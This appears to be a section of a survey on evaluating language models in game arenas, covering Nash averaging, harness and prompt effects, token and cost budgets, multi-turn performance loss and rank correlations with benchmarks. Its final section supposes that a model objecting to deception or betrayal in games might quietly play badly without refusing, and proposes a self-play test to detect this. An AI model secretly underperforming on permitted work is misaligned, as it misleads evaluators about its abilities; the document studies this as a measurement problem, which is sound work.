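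In the three-model cycle, the mix gives each model a weight of one third. When the copy of C enters, A and B keep their thirds and the two copies of C share the remaining third. A's average against this mix is

⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 70% + ⅓ × 30% = 50%,

and the other models also average 50%. The copy has no effect, and the method correctly reports that no model is best.

If one model beats all the others, the method gives it all the weight, and results against anyone else stop counting. A slight change in the results can also shift the weights abruptly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when the method weights tasks, a rating may depend on only a few of them, and the organiser cannot give the important ones more weight.

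That work proposes voting methods instead, treating each comparison as a ballot that ranks the models. One such method, Ranked Pairs, accepts the most decisive pairwise results first and skips any that would complete a cycle. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding copies cannot change which agent Ranked Pairs puts first in an ordinary election. However, voting methods don't show how far apart the models are, only their order.

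Nash averaging was designed for two-player zero-sum games, which excludes Diplomacy and most bargaining. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to games with any number of players and mixed motives. They imagine a coordinator who recommends a model for every seat, and look for recommendations that no player would gain by ignoring. Among these, they choose the ones that players would lose the most by ignoring. A model's rating is the average change in a player's result from switching to that model instead of following the recommendation, which is never above zero. Adding copies of a model doesn't change any of the ratings.

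*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini fell from first place to well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the paper's method even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so it may not have deserved first place, but its fall still shows how much copies can affect an Elo ranking. Game Arena uses the paper's method for Werewolf, which is why the strongest model there scores about zero.

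The same problem can arise when an arena averages results over games. A plain average would count TextArena's nine versions of 2048 separately, although they probably test much the same skill. Public arenas rarely include exact copies of a model, but near-copies are common because developers enter several versions. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies affected their rankings only gradually.

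Ignoring copies is sometimes wrong. If half of the agents that a company's negotiator will meet run on model C, the company should choose the agent that does best against a pool in which C is common, which is B in the example. If organisers publish the full table of pairwise results, readers can apply their own weights.

### Harness and prompt

Experiments that keep the models fixed and change the harness give mixed results. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. That difference is statistically significant, but the evidence that harnesses affect the four models differently falls just short of significance.

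*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks and also found that the rankings changed. For Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek, the best harness depended on the benchmark, while Kimi did best with the same harness on all three. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order on long AI research tasks under three harnesses. The harness mainly affected how consistent each model was from run to run.

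Changing the harness can shift scores a lot without changing the order of the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a set of software repairs, switching harnesses lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, leaving the gap between them at 22 points. The order changes only if a harness suits one model much better than another, or if the models' scores are close. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while twelve models' scores varied by 16.8 points under one harness. On those figures, changing the harness could easily reorder closely ranked models but would seldom move a model from top to bottom. Most of the scores came from single runs, so some of the 4.9-point variation may be due to chance.

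*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate harnesses improved weaker models more than stronger ones on software repairs, much as PieArena's harness did in negotiations. An arena that gives every model an elaborate harness may therefore show smaller gaps between them than one with a minimal harness.

In an arena, a harness that suits one model badly also affects its rivals' ratings, because they beat that model more often. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model under several harnesses when the goal is to evaluate the model itself. In a competition among ten models, using three harnesses for each raises the number of pairings to play from 45 to 405.

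Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition and Devstral-Small's results in Diplomacy showed that prompts can matter as much. In a study by He and colleagues, models reviewed games they had played against themselves and wrote strategy guides, which were then added to their prompts. This kind of help can raise one model's results and lower another's. A guide improved GPT-5-mini's play in Werewolf, but spies who followed one of the guides for Resistance won only 1 of 60 games. Both spies sabotaged the same mission 38 times, compared with 15 without the guide, and a double sabotage gives the other players more information about who the spies are.

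### Equal tokens, equal time and equal cost

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, varied only the number of tokens each model could write. They tested four open models on three sets of mathematics and science questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On all three sets, the leader changed as the limit changed. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 49% with 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B led with 95% when the limit was 4,096.

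Many of these changes reflect how briefly a model writes, because answers cut off by the token limit counted as wrong. On competition mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led overall, but Qwen3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished. On the hardest science questions with a limit of 512 tokens, the smallest model led with 21%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so its lead shows little about reasoning. These models and limits are small by current standards, but a low enough limit could affect longer tasks similarly.

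Two models with equal budgets by one measure can have very unequal budgets by another. For example, model X might cost $10 per million tokens and write 50 tokens a second, while model Y costs $2 per million tokens and writes 100 a second.

| Limit for each model | Tokens for X | Tokens for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 minutes | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| $1 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

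Giving each model the same number of tokens leaves out differences in price and speed. It also allows slightly different amounts of text, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Equal time limits favour fast models, and the results depend on the provider's computers and how busy they are. Equal spending limits favour cheap models, and the amount of use they buy can change whenever prices do.

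Cost is the most useful basis for choosing an agent for routine work, but time matters more if a person is waiting for a reply. A researcher who wants to compare abilities could raise the limit until scores stop improving and report how much each model used.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models on accounting tasks with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Larger budgets raised scores, most of all for expensive models such as Claude Fable 5, which could afford very few tokens at the lower limits. Models given the same budget still have only roughly equal costs, because the test converts dollars into a token limit by assuming nine input tokens for every output token. A model that writes a higher proportion of output tokens will spend more than its budget.

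Token totals can also be a poor guide to cost. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, points out that providers charge much less for text the model has recently read and stored. Two runs with similar totals can therefore differ several-fold in price. This matters in arenas, where a harness may resend the whole match history every turn.

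The accounting test also shows why token use in ordinary results is poor evidence of a budget's effect. Under any one budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, even though raising the budget improved their scores. Models probably use more tokens on hard tasks and still fail them more often. For the same reason, the board game in which Gemini 4 Carbon used the most tokens and finished last doesn't show that long reasoning hurt it. Showing that would require testing it on the same game with different token limits.

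*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) plots each entrant's rating against its token use and, separately, its cost, rather than choosing one basis for comparison. It highlights the entrants whose ratings no rival matches with as few tokens or for as little money.

### The same task whole and in pieces

An arena differs from an ordinary benchmark in both its tasks and its number of turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) kept the tasks the same and divided 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must calculate how long he needs to have 60. In the divided version, a simulated user asks how long Jay needs, then reveals the other facts one at a time. A model that answers too early might say three hours, then fail to correct its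 answer to five after learning that the snowballs melt.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces over several messages, even though the models could answer more than once. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in one message. The models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

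The researchers ran every task ten times so they could measure ability and consistency separately. They measured ability by the score a model reached in its best 10% of runs, and inconsistency by the gap between that score and the one it reached in its worst 10%. Ability fell by 16%, while inconsistency more than doubled. One bad turn can lose a match, so an inconsistent model may do worse than its best play suggests.

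The models' order changed much less than their scores did. Across the five kinds of task that all 15 models attempted, average scores with the instruction given whole and given in pieces have a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Single-turn scores greatly overstated how well the models would do in conversation, but they were a good guide to which models would do better. They were a less reliable guide for particular tasks. At calling software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third of 15 when it got the whole instruction and twelfth when it got the pieces, and its score fell from 98% to 36%.

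*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) again found losses in all five models it tested, and the best single-turn models did not always lose the least. But two other papers suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss.

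These conversations have no opponent, and the difficulty comes from information that arrives late. Some arenas largely remove that difficulty, as Game Arena's chess harness does by sending the full position on every turn. Each move then resembles a new single-turn question, although the position depends on earlier moves. Laban and Hayashi tried something similar by repeating all the earlier pieces with each new one. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it scored with whole instructions. A chess position completely replaces the history, whereas the repeated pieces arrived in a conversation that still contained the model's early answers. An agent running a simulated shop is closer to the divided tasks because it has to combine emails, deliveries and prices that arrive over many months.

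### Arena ranks and single-turn scores

Several arena papers report how closely their rankings match those of ordinary benchmarks. Guo et al. compared the rankings from their League of LLMs with rankings from fixed tests in mathematics and programming. He et al. compared ten models' SocialGym ratings with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the rank correlations.

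| Contest | Benchmark | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems set by rivals | LiveCodeBench | 8 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics problems set by rivals | MATH500 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Hidden-role games | MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.81 |
| Economic games | MMLU-Pro | 10 | −0.05 |

The high correlations for mathematics and programming are unsurprising, because the contests and the benchmarks use similar problems. The hidden-role result is more interesting, but the ten models range from very small ones to GPT-5-mini. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, because the smallest models do badly at almost everything that requires following a discussion. The economic games are the best evidence in the table that arenas measure something different from the benchmarks, but with ten models, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

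*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) used Kendall's tau to compare its dialogue-game ranking of five newer models with four other rankings. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.60 for LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, 0.40 for the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for a web-browsing test. Five models form only ten pairs, so each drop of 0.20 means one more pair is in opposite orders. Two random rankings of five models would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time.

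Model rankings also differ between arena games, so no single correlation describes how arenas relate to benchmarks. In Game Arena's February results, the rank correlation between chess and poker is 0.16 for the ten models that played both. Between chess and Werewolf, it is 0.62 for the eight models that played both. A benchmark that predicted the chess ranking well would therefore be very unlikely to predict the poker ranking well.

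### Effort as an assumption

A score measures a model's ability only if the model tries its best. Arena games often involve actions a model might object to, such as deceiving other players, driving a competitor out of business or attacking an ally. A model that objects may play badly without refusing, and its low rating would look like a lack of skill. Its losses would also raise the ratings of the opponents that beat it.

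Self-play could test for this the way *Skill Issue* tested whether a model plays worse in some languages. An organiser could describe the same zero-sum game to one copy of a model as an abstract puzzle and to the other as a game of betrayal, then swap the roles. A consistent gap between the copies' scores would show that the description affects play, though one of the descriptions might simply have confused the model. If the doubts appear in the model's written reasoning, that might help to separate the two explanations.
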